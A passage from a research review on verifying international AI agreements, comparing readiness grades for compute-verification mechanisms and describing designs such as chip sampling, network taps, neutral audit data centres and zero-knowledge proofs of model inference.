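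The September paper grades another 20 mechanisms, all for governing inference. Its definitions of the grades differ from those in the April paper, although Ansari describes the scale as identical. The top grade now depends on whether the commercial building blocks are in production, and Ansari assesses separately whether they would give a regulator enough assurance. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms get the top grade, including the reporting of evaluation results by AI companies, which Ansari describes as neither independent nor cryptographic attestation. Monitoring the power used by each request gets the lowest grade because no vendor in the sample offers it as a product, even though data centres already have power meters.

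Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate whole agreements instead of mechanisms. They ask whether states could verify an agreement today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. For rules on data-centre computations, the answers are "no" today and "yes" after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they are "very limited" and "limited". A joint system for detecting AI emergencies goes from "no" to "maybe". The ratings rest on explicitly pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties may have to cover military and intelligence uses. A "yes" is therefore a stronger claim than a "high" from Scher and Thiergart, although it depends on five years of work that nobody has yet done.

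In their discussion of open problems, Baker and colleagues list the work that remains for each layer of verification instead of grading its readiness. They sort this work into hardware, computer science and organisational tasks. Such a list is harder to summarise for a minister than a set of grades, but more useful to a funder, who can see specific tasks that remain, such as designing and manufacturing a tamper-proof enclosure for servers.

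### Why the grades disagree

The sharpest disagreement in the table is over locating chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the timing method "high", while Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-based location tracking "low". Most of the disagreement comes from how the papers define their grades. Differing optimism is an unlikely cause, since Aaron Scher co-wrote both papers. In the 2024 paper, "high" means that engineers broadly know how to build the mechanism, even if building it takes them two to four years, while "low" in the 2025 paper means that no functional prototype exists yet. The same mechanism can meet both definitions, because the first measures how difficult the remaining work is and the second measures how much has been finished.

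Trusted execution environments moved from "requires R&D" in Ansari's April paper to "near-term" in September, but the two ratings were based on different questions, so the change doesn't necessarily mean the technology improved. In April, Ansari asked whether such environments could attest to AI workloads, including large training runs, to the standard that governance requires. The September question was whether the technical basis for attesting to inference is available, and several infrastructure providers already sell it.

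Workload classification is the clearest example of a grade that depends on the prover. Ansari rates the classifiers described earlier as deployable when the cloud provider cooperates, but only near-term when the prover disguises training as something else. No systematic tests support the near-term grade. Ansari also notes that accuracy falls when developers split training between providers.

Even "near-term" may be too high a rating. Ansari maps it to TRL 4–6, and NASA's level 4 requires a component to have worked in a laboratory. A classifier that nobody has tested on disguised workloads has not reached level 4 for detecting them. On a strict reading, the classifier is at level 7 or above for cooperative use but at level 2 or 3 for adversarial use, even if the software is identical.

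Scher and Thiergart's "high" rating for classification applies to a version in which inspectors first see the code while the data centre runs its usual approved workloads. The inspectors train a classifier on measurements from those runs, and ask to see the code again only if the measurements change. Without that access, Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford to disguise at least some signals. They suggest that making training less efficient, at an extra cost of perhaps 20%, could hide the difference in how heavily training and inference use the chips. That would add $20 million to a $100 million training run, a small sum for a government that may be willing to spend billions on evasion.

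A grade for workload classification is therefore incomplete unless it names the claim and the adversary. A regulator can use the grade "deployable, for telling training from other work at a cloud company that isn't hiding anything". "Deployable" alone could lead a treaty negotiator to rely on a tool that has only been tried on honest users. Ansari's *Beyond Training* follows this principle and rates each mechanism against a named type of adversary. None of the 20 mechanisms it rates, including the 15 with the top grade, is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

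### How researchers arrive at a grade

The grades come mainly from reading papers and talking to people. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the literature and consulted experts. They have low confidence in most of their estimates and call them quick and preliminary. Barnett and colleagues describe theirs as preliminary best estimates. Harack and colleagues combined a literature review with informal conversations across disciplines. Ansari's April grades are one author's assessment of published work, without formal expert elicitation or independent readiness review, which Ansari lists as a limitation.

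Governments use a more formal procedure for expensive purchases. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) covers how to assess whether a technology is mature enough to build into a system such as a satellite or a weapon without too much risk. GAO recommends care because immature technologies have caused delays and cost overruns. None of the AI grades above came from such an assessment.

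Only the September paper measured whether a second person would give the same grades. A second rater independently graded seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74 but cautions against reading much into it. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Without the weighting, kappa falls to 0.53. Seven mechanisms are too few to settle the matter, because five matches out of seven are statistically compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere between about 30% and 96%.

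Some raters are grading their own ideas. Scher and Thiergart present the classifier based on temporary code access as one of the mechanisms that had received little attention before their report, and they rate it "high". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a device for taps on a cluster's cables and estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. These estimates are useful because inventors usually know their designs best. But inventors also have an incentive to be optimistic, and unexpected problems tend to appear only once someone builds the device.

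The papers also share authors and sources. Scher contributed to three of the five sets of ratings described here, counting Harack and colleagues'. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' rating of "low" to support the grade for on-chip metering, which uses counters inside the chip to record how much computation it does. Agreement between two of these papers that on-chip mechanisms are immature is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent papers.

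The grades are still useful. A literature review can establish fairly reliably whether anyone has published a working prototype, and the authors agree that inspections need no new technology. It is much less reliable on how a mechanism would hold up against a determined state, because public papers rarely include such tests. Ansari also notes that classified or proprietary work may be further ahead than the open literature. The grades omit error rates too. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable for coarse detection but observes that no published study has measured its false alarm rate. A better method would have several engineers grade the same mechanisms separately, without knowing who proposed them, and publish their disagreements.

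### Treaties need the least mature mechanisms

Ansari's April paper rates how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary self-regulation. Its main finding is that domestic regulators can do much with tools that exist or nearly exist, such as cloud companies' billing records, checks on customers' identities and workload classification, but a treaty needs tools that don't require states to trust each other's companies, and most of these have not been built.

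Ansari's scheme has six core mechanisms for treaty verification. Ansari rates four as "requires R&D": on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, off-switches built into chips, and FlexHEG, a sealed guard processor beside the AI chip. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable, and controls on the chip supply chain as deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions but near-term for full control of production.

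The finding is therefore a little less bleak than Ansari's summary of it. The two mature mechanisms both depend on access, and Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace missing technology. Ansari's ratings support the view that states could not yet verify a treaty remotely. They are less informative about a treaty that lets inspectors into the buildings, although inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot watch a site continuously. Ansari also cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the framework, consider that level not yet feasible, so even "physical inspection" covers versions with very different grades.

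Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI development and similarly found that most rely on at least some mechanisms with low readiness.

### How long it would take

Published time estimates range from a few months to about a decade. They are hard to compare because each one has a different start and end point.

| What has to happen | Estimate | Who estimated it |
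|---|---|---|
| Build a demonstration device for taps on a cluster's cables | A small team for a few months | Its designers, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* |
| Design, build and deploy verification hardware outside the chip | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Add a sealed processor to existing chips to report their location | 1–2 years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
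| Make trusted execution environments usable for verification | 1–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Develop new on-chip mechanisms and spread them widely | 18 months to 4 years, then another 4 years | CNAS, as cited by Ansari |
| Bring zero-knowledge proofs of inference into use | Roughly 5–10 years, the general range for "requires R&D" | Ansari, September |

Retrofits are quicker because they don't change the AI chip. The extra hardware can be made with older, simpler processes, which also makes it easier for both sides to inspect. A basic requirement of Cankaya's design for verification between rival states is that the equipment can be added quickly to existing data centres. The cost depends on which cables the verifier taps. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps on the much faster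 links inside it about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the outside links and $20 million to $150 million for the inside ones.

"Several months" looks like a best case. Harack and colleagues say that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of deploying a network-based scheme at scale. A few months may be enough to build a demonstration that works on a bench, but would leave little time for the work that matters most against an adversarial prover, which is having a rival government's engineers attack the device and the designers fix the flaws they find.

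New on-chip mechanisms take longest to reach the field because someone has to design and manufacture the chip, which then has to replace those already in use. The CNAS figures add up to between five and a half and eight years, which Ansari gives as "6 to 8+". Ansari compares this with the period in which a few companies still dominate advanced chip-making and governments can therefore insist on new features. That period might end around 2032 (pessimistic) or 2036 (optimistic). Work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034, so a slow project would miss the 2032 date. The comparison is rough because Ansari applies the same CNAS range to all four of the highest-priority mechanisms instead of estimating each one.

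The four years for new chips to spread may be too long if spread is measured by share of total computing capacity. Newly sold capacity is doubling every nine months, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier. If that continued and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would make up about 16% of total capacity after two years and under 3% after four. But the old chips could still do everything they can do today, so a rule that limits the absolute size of a training run has to account for them until they break down or their owners destroy them.

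Most of the estimates also assume that someone decides to start. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that states could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in under a year. Two years later, that estimate is still untested because governments have not shown the political will it assumes. For the simpler mechanisms, engineering time may be a small part of the total delay.

### Ready does not mean sufficient

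Readiness describes whether a mechanism works as designed, not whether the resulting evidence is good enough to act on. Scher and Thiergart give one of their "high" ratings, with a time of under a year, to AI companies reporting their own evaluation results, but add that such reports provide very little confidence on their own. Further development would not fix this, because the companies would still be reporting on themselves.

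How much evidence is enough is partly a political question. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. As War on the Rocks points out, neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a government's judgement about how much remaining uncertainty it should accept, and the number chosen had no bearing on how ready the seismometers were.

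Suppose that seismometers picked up 50 suspicious events in a year and that five were secret nuclear tests. Inspecting three events at random would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would have a 55% chance. A government that insisted on a 90% chance would have needed 18 inspections. Scientists can calculate these percentages if they can estimate the number of suspicious events, but the calculation cannot determine whether 28% is acceptable. That depends on how much a secret test would harm the other side, what would happen to a cheat who was caught, and how much the inspectors would learn about unrelated military secrets.

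Later negotiators openly accepted imperfect verification. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told senators considering a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's layers of procedures were still effective. Harack and colleagues, who recount this testimony, expect states negotiating over AI to face the same choice and to weigh each gain in certainty against the expense, security risks, delay and slower computation it would bring.

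How certain a government needs to be can also change which mechanism it should develop first. If a 50% chance of detection would deter a company from under-reporting a training run, random checks of existing cloud records might be enough. A state that feared a rival's secret weapons project might want a 95% chance and early warning. It could then have good reason to fund a mechanism that is years from working, even if a cheaper one is already on sale.

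## Complete verification systems designed on paper

Several researchers have designed complete systems that combine mechanisms, because network taps alone cannot find a hidden data centre and chip tracking alone cannot show what the chips computed. A design study can show whether the parts would cover every way of cheating the designers have thought of, what they might cost and which parts nobody can build yet. It cannot give an error rate, because nobody has built the system. Its conclusion that the verifier will probably catch a cheat depends on every part working as described.

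### Catching a training run by sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presented the first full scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips, each holding a "shard" of millions or billions of numbers. In Shavit's scheme, firmware briefly freezes the chip at random moments, copies the shard to the prover's storage and records a hash of it. The timing must be random, or the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. Two different training runs would almost never produce the same shard, so a snapshot identifies the run that produced it.

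The prover also keeps a transcript of every run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights at intervals. It gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. When an inspector finds a snapshot on a chip, the prover has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides take the transcript to a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both trust, with no connection to the outside. There they re-run a few segments to check whether training leads from one saved copy of the weights to the next. If it does, they can check the transcript against the rule, for example by adding up the compute or searching the data for forbidden material.

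Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. Governments also keep a directory that records who owns each chip from the factory onward, so that a prover cannot train on chips the verifier does not know about.

For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's sampling formula simplifies to:

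chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − u × v)

Here p is the chance of detection that the verifier wants, u is the share of the prover's chips that the run uses, and v is the chance that a chip from the run holds a snapshot. Suppose a prover with 100,000 H100 chips spreads a run of 10^25 FLOP over a year. The run needs about 315 chips working at full speed, so u is about 0.3%. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors come monthly, v is 95%. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 770 chip inspections a year. Each monthly round has only a 17% chance of finding a chip from the run, but twelve rounds together bring the chance to 90%. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60 chip inspections a year would give the same chance.

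A snapshot taken before a run crosses the legal limit does not prove a violation. The formula's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach twice the limit, unless the verifier halves its threshold.

Shavit also estimated that catching a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere on earth would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. This assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity. If capacity doubled every nine months, as newly sold capacity has recently done, catching runs of that size would take about 3,700 inspectors three years later. Shavit expects the largest runs to remain detectable with few samples because those runs will grow too.

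The main unsolved problem is detecting a false training transcript. The prover knows the true transcript, and might use more compute than the original run to construct a false one that ends in the same weights. Shavit started from "proof of learning", a method for settling who trained a model, but other researchers had already found ways to fool it. Shavit suggests partial defences. The prover could commit to its data and settings before training starts, and the verifier could keep some of its tests secret. The prover would also have to start each run from random weights generated from a short seed, which would stop it from presenting one long run as several short ones.

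Firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips until firmware can, but a cheater could hide a training run on those chips.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to be redundant. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that, if it worked fully, could on its own let a verifier answer every question it has about large-scale compute. The table shows how the three technical layers would do this.

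| Layer | Did the declared work happen as declared? | Does it follow the rule? | Did known chips do other large jobs? | Are there hidden clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign certificates of what they ran | Chips sign the results of tests | Locked start-up software keeps the prover from leaving out certificates | Chips refuse to run forbidden work |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips matches the declared job | Separate, trusted chips run the tests | Some traffic does not fit any declared job | Inspectors track chips from factory to destruction |
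| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Trusted chips re-run parts of the job | Separate, trusted chips run the tests | Chips use more power than the declared jobs need | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden work |

Each of the two off-chip layers could use the other's methods for finding hidden clusters. On-chip features would give the most detail, but if the features in existing chips turn out to be insecure, the chips would have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing hardware, but precise checks might need a device for every chip, and the strongest taps would require changes to proprietary networking parts.

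The other three layers rely on people, and each uses one method for all four questions. A whistleblower programme would let staff see in confidence what their employer has declared, so they could report false statements. Regular meetings with the verifier would make it harder for a state to silence staff. Interviewers would ask staff a narrow set of agreed questions and look for inconsistent answers. National intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted messages and hacking, without needing the prover's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations this way.

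These methods work best when a violation needs many accomplices. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 people the chance falls to 18%, and a state would choose those 20 for their loyalty. AI could reduce the number of engineers a secret project needs, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

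People can also protect the technical layers. To sabotage a chip design, a prover would normally have to involve many employees at the manufacturer, because design changes need several approvals and leave a paper trail.

Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could evade all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. A state that tried to use all six layers today would therefore depend mainly on informants and staff who disclose information.

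The six layers are also not fully independent. A small, loyal team weakens all three personnel layers at once, and both off-chip layers need trusted chips to analyse their data. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. If the three personnel layers always failed together, and the two off-chip layers did too, that figure would rise to 12.5%.

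The study rests on a literature review and 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. Baker and colleagues asked the specialists to point out errors or answer narrow technical questions. The team also looked for ways to evade its own designs on paper, and found a plausible answer to every one it identified. This is useful evidence that the approach has no known fatal flaw, but its strength depends on how inventive the authors and interviewees were.

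### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort would make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, without relying on speculative advances in technology. One of their schemes relies mainly on narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and a neutral data centre that both sides build and check together.

The hardware in the prover's data centre produces commitments to the code, data and settings of each computation. Later, the prover encrypts the actual data and sends it to the neutral site. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments and run the verifier's secret tests on it. Both sides learn the result, but the verifier does not see the data and the prover does not see the tests.

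Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses "confidential computing" features, which are meant to keep data private while proving what a chip ran. Some leading AI chips already have these features, so states could introduce this version quickly. The second puts new devices on the network that commit to all traffic, and has inspectors confirm that no other connections exist. States could use both, so that a flaw in the chips would not undermine the evidence from the network.

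Older chip plants can make devices that only hash traffic, so the two sides could make them together. They could not jointly make a leading AI chip this way, because nobody can examine its complete structure without destroying the chip. Adding new features to such chips might also require both Nvidia and Huawei to cooperate.

The neutral data centre is the least developed part, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for one as a research priority. It would bring both countries' most valuable AI secrets into one building, and the host country might be able to seize them if the agreement collapsed. Militaries are unlikely to send their data there, so Harack and colleagues suggest studying military data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to a secret location.

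### One request through Cankaya's system

Cankaya's 2026 design for MIRI does the checking inside the prover's data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. It also collects much more detailed evidence than Shavit's design. Cankaya argues that total training compute, or the split between training and inference, reveals too little about compliance with rules such as "deploy only approved models", so the system records enough to identify every job.

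Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a contract. The request goes to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips that can communicate with the rest of the world only through monitored cables.

1. The request arrives as light in an optical fibre. A splitter made of fused glass fibres sends a copy to the tap, mixed with file transfers and other users' traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets. It runs no software and cannot tell where one request ends and the next begins. It does not add time stamps, because a dishonest tap could hide information in their last digits.
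3. The hashes leave through the prover's equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back. This removes any message hidden in the light itself, and sending the hashes in batches removes any hidden in their timing. The verifier's equipment confirms that the hashes came through unchanged.
4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest that links hashes to requests.
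5. At some later date, the verifier picks hashes at random. Its challenge enters an isolated audit room in the data centre through a one-way cable.
6. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the computation, including the weights, the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together.
7. At least three sets of computers check the hashes and repeat the computation. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. They come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.
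8. Each set checks the work against the rules. Was it inference, did it use an approved model, and was the summary free of forbidden content?
9. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

A chip fast enough for step 7 is too complex to secure. Cankaya's solution is to put a small, simple device in charge of it. The device keeps the prover's claimed answer to itself and passes only the inputs to a fast, untrusted AI chip. The chip cannot return the claimed answer by copying it, because it never receives it. (Cankaya would replace the whole audit room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.)

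The check can end early in three ways. If the prover cannot produce traffic that matches the hashes, it fails the challenge outright. If the traffic matches but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the prover may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the audit room produce different results from one another, no result leaves the room and the mismatch leads to an investigation.

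Requiring agreement protects the prover against a rigged verifier machine, but it also lets a guilty prover program its own computers to disagree whenever the verdict would be "violation". The result would then be an unexplained fault instead of a proven breach. The third party's verdict would make this look suspicious, but would not prove it. The verifier could also abuse faults, since a deliberate fault can signal one bit of secret information. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults.

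### Can two rivals trust the same chip?

Shavit's trusted cluster and the neutral data centre need computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues think that rivals might be able to trust simple devices with published designs. Engineers from both sides would vet each design, watch the manufacturing and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI chips that both sides trust. One reason is that sabotage can be very hard to detect. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

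The other reason is the record of nuclear arms control. To confirm that an object is a warhead, an inspector has to measure its radiation, but the measurements can reveal how the warhead works. So engineers designed "information barriers", instruments that take the measurement and display only yes or no. The host has to trust that the instrument does not leak the data, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged the answer. One such system, CIVET, used jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

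According to Cankaya, three decades of this work produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips, and a review Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. This is strong evidence that the problem is hard but weaker evidence that nobody can solve it, because governments may have had little reason to finish the instruments without a treaty that required them. But an AI chip is far more complicated than anything in an information barrier.

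Cankaya instead proposes avoiding shared chips. Each side brings computers it trusts, and the system compares their answers. The only parts both sides have to trust are splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. These contain no logic, and an inspector can examine a glass splitter under a microscope. Either side should also be able to remove a part at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

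This reply is convincing about who has to trust which computer, but it depends on the computers not sharing a flaw and on guards making sure that no hidden cable or radio signal bypasses the glass. The dispute is only over simple chips from older plants, because Harack and colleagues accept that nobody can fully check a leading AI chip. If Cankaya is right about the simple chips too, a neutral data centre could still work, but each side would need its own computers in it.

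### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, recommends a political programme that includes verification. In its scenario, which is not a forecast, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

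Cankaya's system mostly records what the chips do and audits it afterwards. Plan A would also make forbidden training physically slow on chips that are supposed to serve users. Racks that train a model together constantly exchange weight updates, whereas racks that serve users mainly send out text. Plan A would therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining connections. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one update to a trillion-weight model would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per weight. Plan A would also wipe each rack's memory at intervals so that the rack could not slowly accumulate the results of training. Taps and re-runs would check the output.

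A cheater could respond by sending fewer and smaller updates. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained with updates that were compressed 146-fold and exchanged once every 30 steps. The same method would shrink an update for a trillion-weight model from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send at the limit. If 30 steps took five minutes to compute, training would be about ten times slower, but still possible. The slowdown could be much greater, since nobody has shown that the method works for a leading model spread across thousands of racks, and memory wipes would make it harder still.

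Critics have also asked how a re-run would distinguish training from inference, since a computer can repeat both. The proposal's defenders reply that the verifier only has to check the program against a list of approved code and approved weights. They concede another objection, that a re-run computer controlled by the verifier could leak the prover's research methods. Such a leak would matter less in the default version of Plan A, because the two countries would already share much of their research. Cankaya assumes that each side wants to steal the other's secrets, so the two designs suit different political conditions.

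The broader plan is also disputed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that attempting the plan would fail to achieve its aims and would destroy other things the critic values. AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that much remains uncertain and lists research on whether the plan is feasible and desirable.

### What remains untested

Each of these complete systems is at about level 2 (a formulated concept) on NASA's scale, although some parts are already on sale. The designs also leave parts of the task to others. For example, a commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that the design fails if a government and its companies can build data centres without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agreed and called chip tracking a very important problem that is more political than technical. The design therefore needs something like Shavit's directory of chip owners before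 its audits can show that a country is complying.

Training is another gap. When chips train a model together, most of the relevant data travels over internal links that are much faster and more expensive to tap than the outside connections. One suggestion in the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the online version of the draft, is to sample these links at random so that the prover cannot predict which one the verifier will record or when. The same discussion recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Such an audit can show what a model does but may not reveal how the developer trained it.

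Even for inference, nobody knows whether accounting for traffic this way would work in a busy data centre. In Cankaya's design, all outgoing traffic should ideally follow from recorded inputs and activity. But real traffic includes engineers' remote logins, file transfers and scheduling messages, much of which has nothing to do with a model's answers. Cankaya asks readers how much of it a verifier could realistically account for. Any traffic exempted would give the prover a channel that the re-runs do not check. The draft also leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them, given that a power line can carry a hidden signal.

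Testing the parts separately will not show how the whole system behaves. If each of the nine steps in Cankaya's process worked 99.9% of the time, about one check in 110 would have a fault. At a million checks a day, the two sides would have roughly 9,000 faults to explain. The actual rate could be far higher or lower, and engineers can only measure it by running the full chain on ordinary work for months.

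Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes of the verification equipment and running pilots, then inviting world-class attackers, possibly including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it before it is manufactured at scale. This order makes good use of the few people capable of such attacks, and it would reveal design flaws before anyone had installed the equipment in hundreds of data centres.

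## Cryptographic proofs of training and inference

In Cankaya's design, several computers repeat a declared job and check one another, because the two sides cannot agree on a single machine to trust. A zero-knowledge proof would make those computers unnecessary, because the verifier can check it on an ordinary processor. Proofs now exist for single requests to a model with 400 billion weights, but proofs for full training runs exist only as designs.

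### What a proof guarantees

For inference, the provider must prove that a set of weights both matches its published commitment and produces the given reply from the given prompt. This claim is false if the provider used a cheaper model.

A proof system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier. It is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, zero-knowledge means that someone who has never seen the weights, but who can choose the verifier's random questions in advance, could produce an imitation that nobody can tell from a real proof. All three are properties of a mathematical protocol, so a theorem can establish them against every feasible cheating strategy, not only those tried in an experiment.

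The verifier can use random numbers to check a computation with less work than repeating it. For example, to check that two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C, the verifier could recompute the product, which takes a billion multiplications. It can instead pick a list r of 1,000 random numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes three million. If each random number has about 2^124 possible values, as in the proof system that *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes, the chance that the two results agree when C has even one wrong entry is about one in 10^37.

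The verifier doesn't hold A, B and C, which contain the weights and the model's intermediate results. The prover therefore commits to them with a Merkle tree, hashing the entries and then hashing the hashes in pairs until one root remains. Later it can reveal one entry out of a billion along with 30 hashes, which let the verifier confirm that the entry belongs under that root. Before hashing, the prover also encodes the data with an error-correcting code, so that a change to one entry alters about half of the positions. Sable's verifier can therefore check just 153 random positions.

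To avoid live interaction with the verifier, the prover generates the random questions itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, a method called Fiat–Shamir. It cannot choose the questions, but it can alter a detail and hash again to get new ones. A 95% detection rate, which would deter cheating elsewhere, is therefore too low here, because a prover that escapes detection 5% of the time needs only about 20 attempts. Solberg calculates a soundness error (the maximum chance that one attempt at a false proof succeeds) of 2^-103 for Sable, so a prover that computed 2^80 hashes would have at most about one chance in eight million of succeeding.

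### Exact integers and rounded fractions

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, which in the simplest case means whole numbers below some prime, with sums that wrap round to zero. The order of additions does not affect the result. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a few leading digits and round off the rest, so the order can matter. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 because the next number the format can hold is 258. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A chip may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. The resulting rounding differences can change a token, which can change every token after it.

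Most teams avoid this problem by proving an integer version of the model. But the proof's equations are checked modulo a prime, so a prover could swap one integer for another with the same remainder. Modulo 7, for example, a prover could replace 10 with 3 and every equation would still hold. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, and sums inside a language model can reach half of that, so Solberg had to prove a bound for every operation to show that no value wraps around.

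The other obstacle is the quantity of data. Running one text of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights produces a record of about 600 billion numbers, too many to fit in the memory of the machine Solberg used. Sable works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values instead of storing them.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) surveyed the earlier systems. ZKML (2024) took about an hour to prove an inference by a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. zkLLM (2024) proved a pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. VeriLoRA (2026) extended proofs to fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. It took about 250 seconds to prove one step on one small batch, also for a model with 13 billion weights.

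Proving full training looked infeasible by comparison. Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of roughly 500,000 times, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

Inference proofs improved quickly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework meant to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, by proving small pieces and merging the proofs. A system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Anthropic's technical report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Anthropic's own FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on the same model, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. This is some 5,700 times faster, but FlashProve reaches that speed by working on many requests at once.

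### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the company had publicly committed to building a prototype of this kind. Providers have their own reason to want such a system, because a proof can expose an insider or intruder who tampers with the model.

Anthropic's staff worked on FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights. The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and the commitment serves about 16 million requests. A customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once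 and a proof of about 19 MB for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needed to process the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The overhead relative to a real service would probably be lower, because the measured baseline was reading a prompt, which takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply. A regulator could also reduce the overhead by asking for fewer proofs. If the provider committed to every request and reply, and the regulator then picked one in 1,000 at random for proof, the extra GPU time would be about 7–9%.

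Sable, which Solberg's company MoonMath.ai released the same month, has different trade-offs. Solberg compares the two systems and has an interest in the result, but also lists FlashProve's advantages.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
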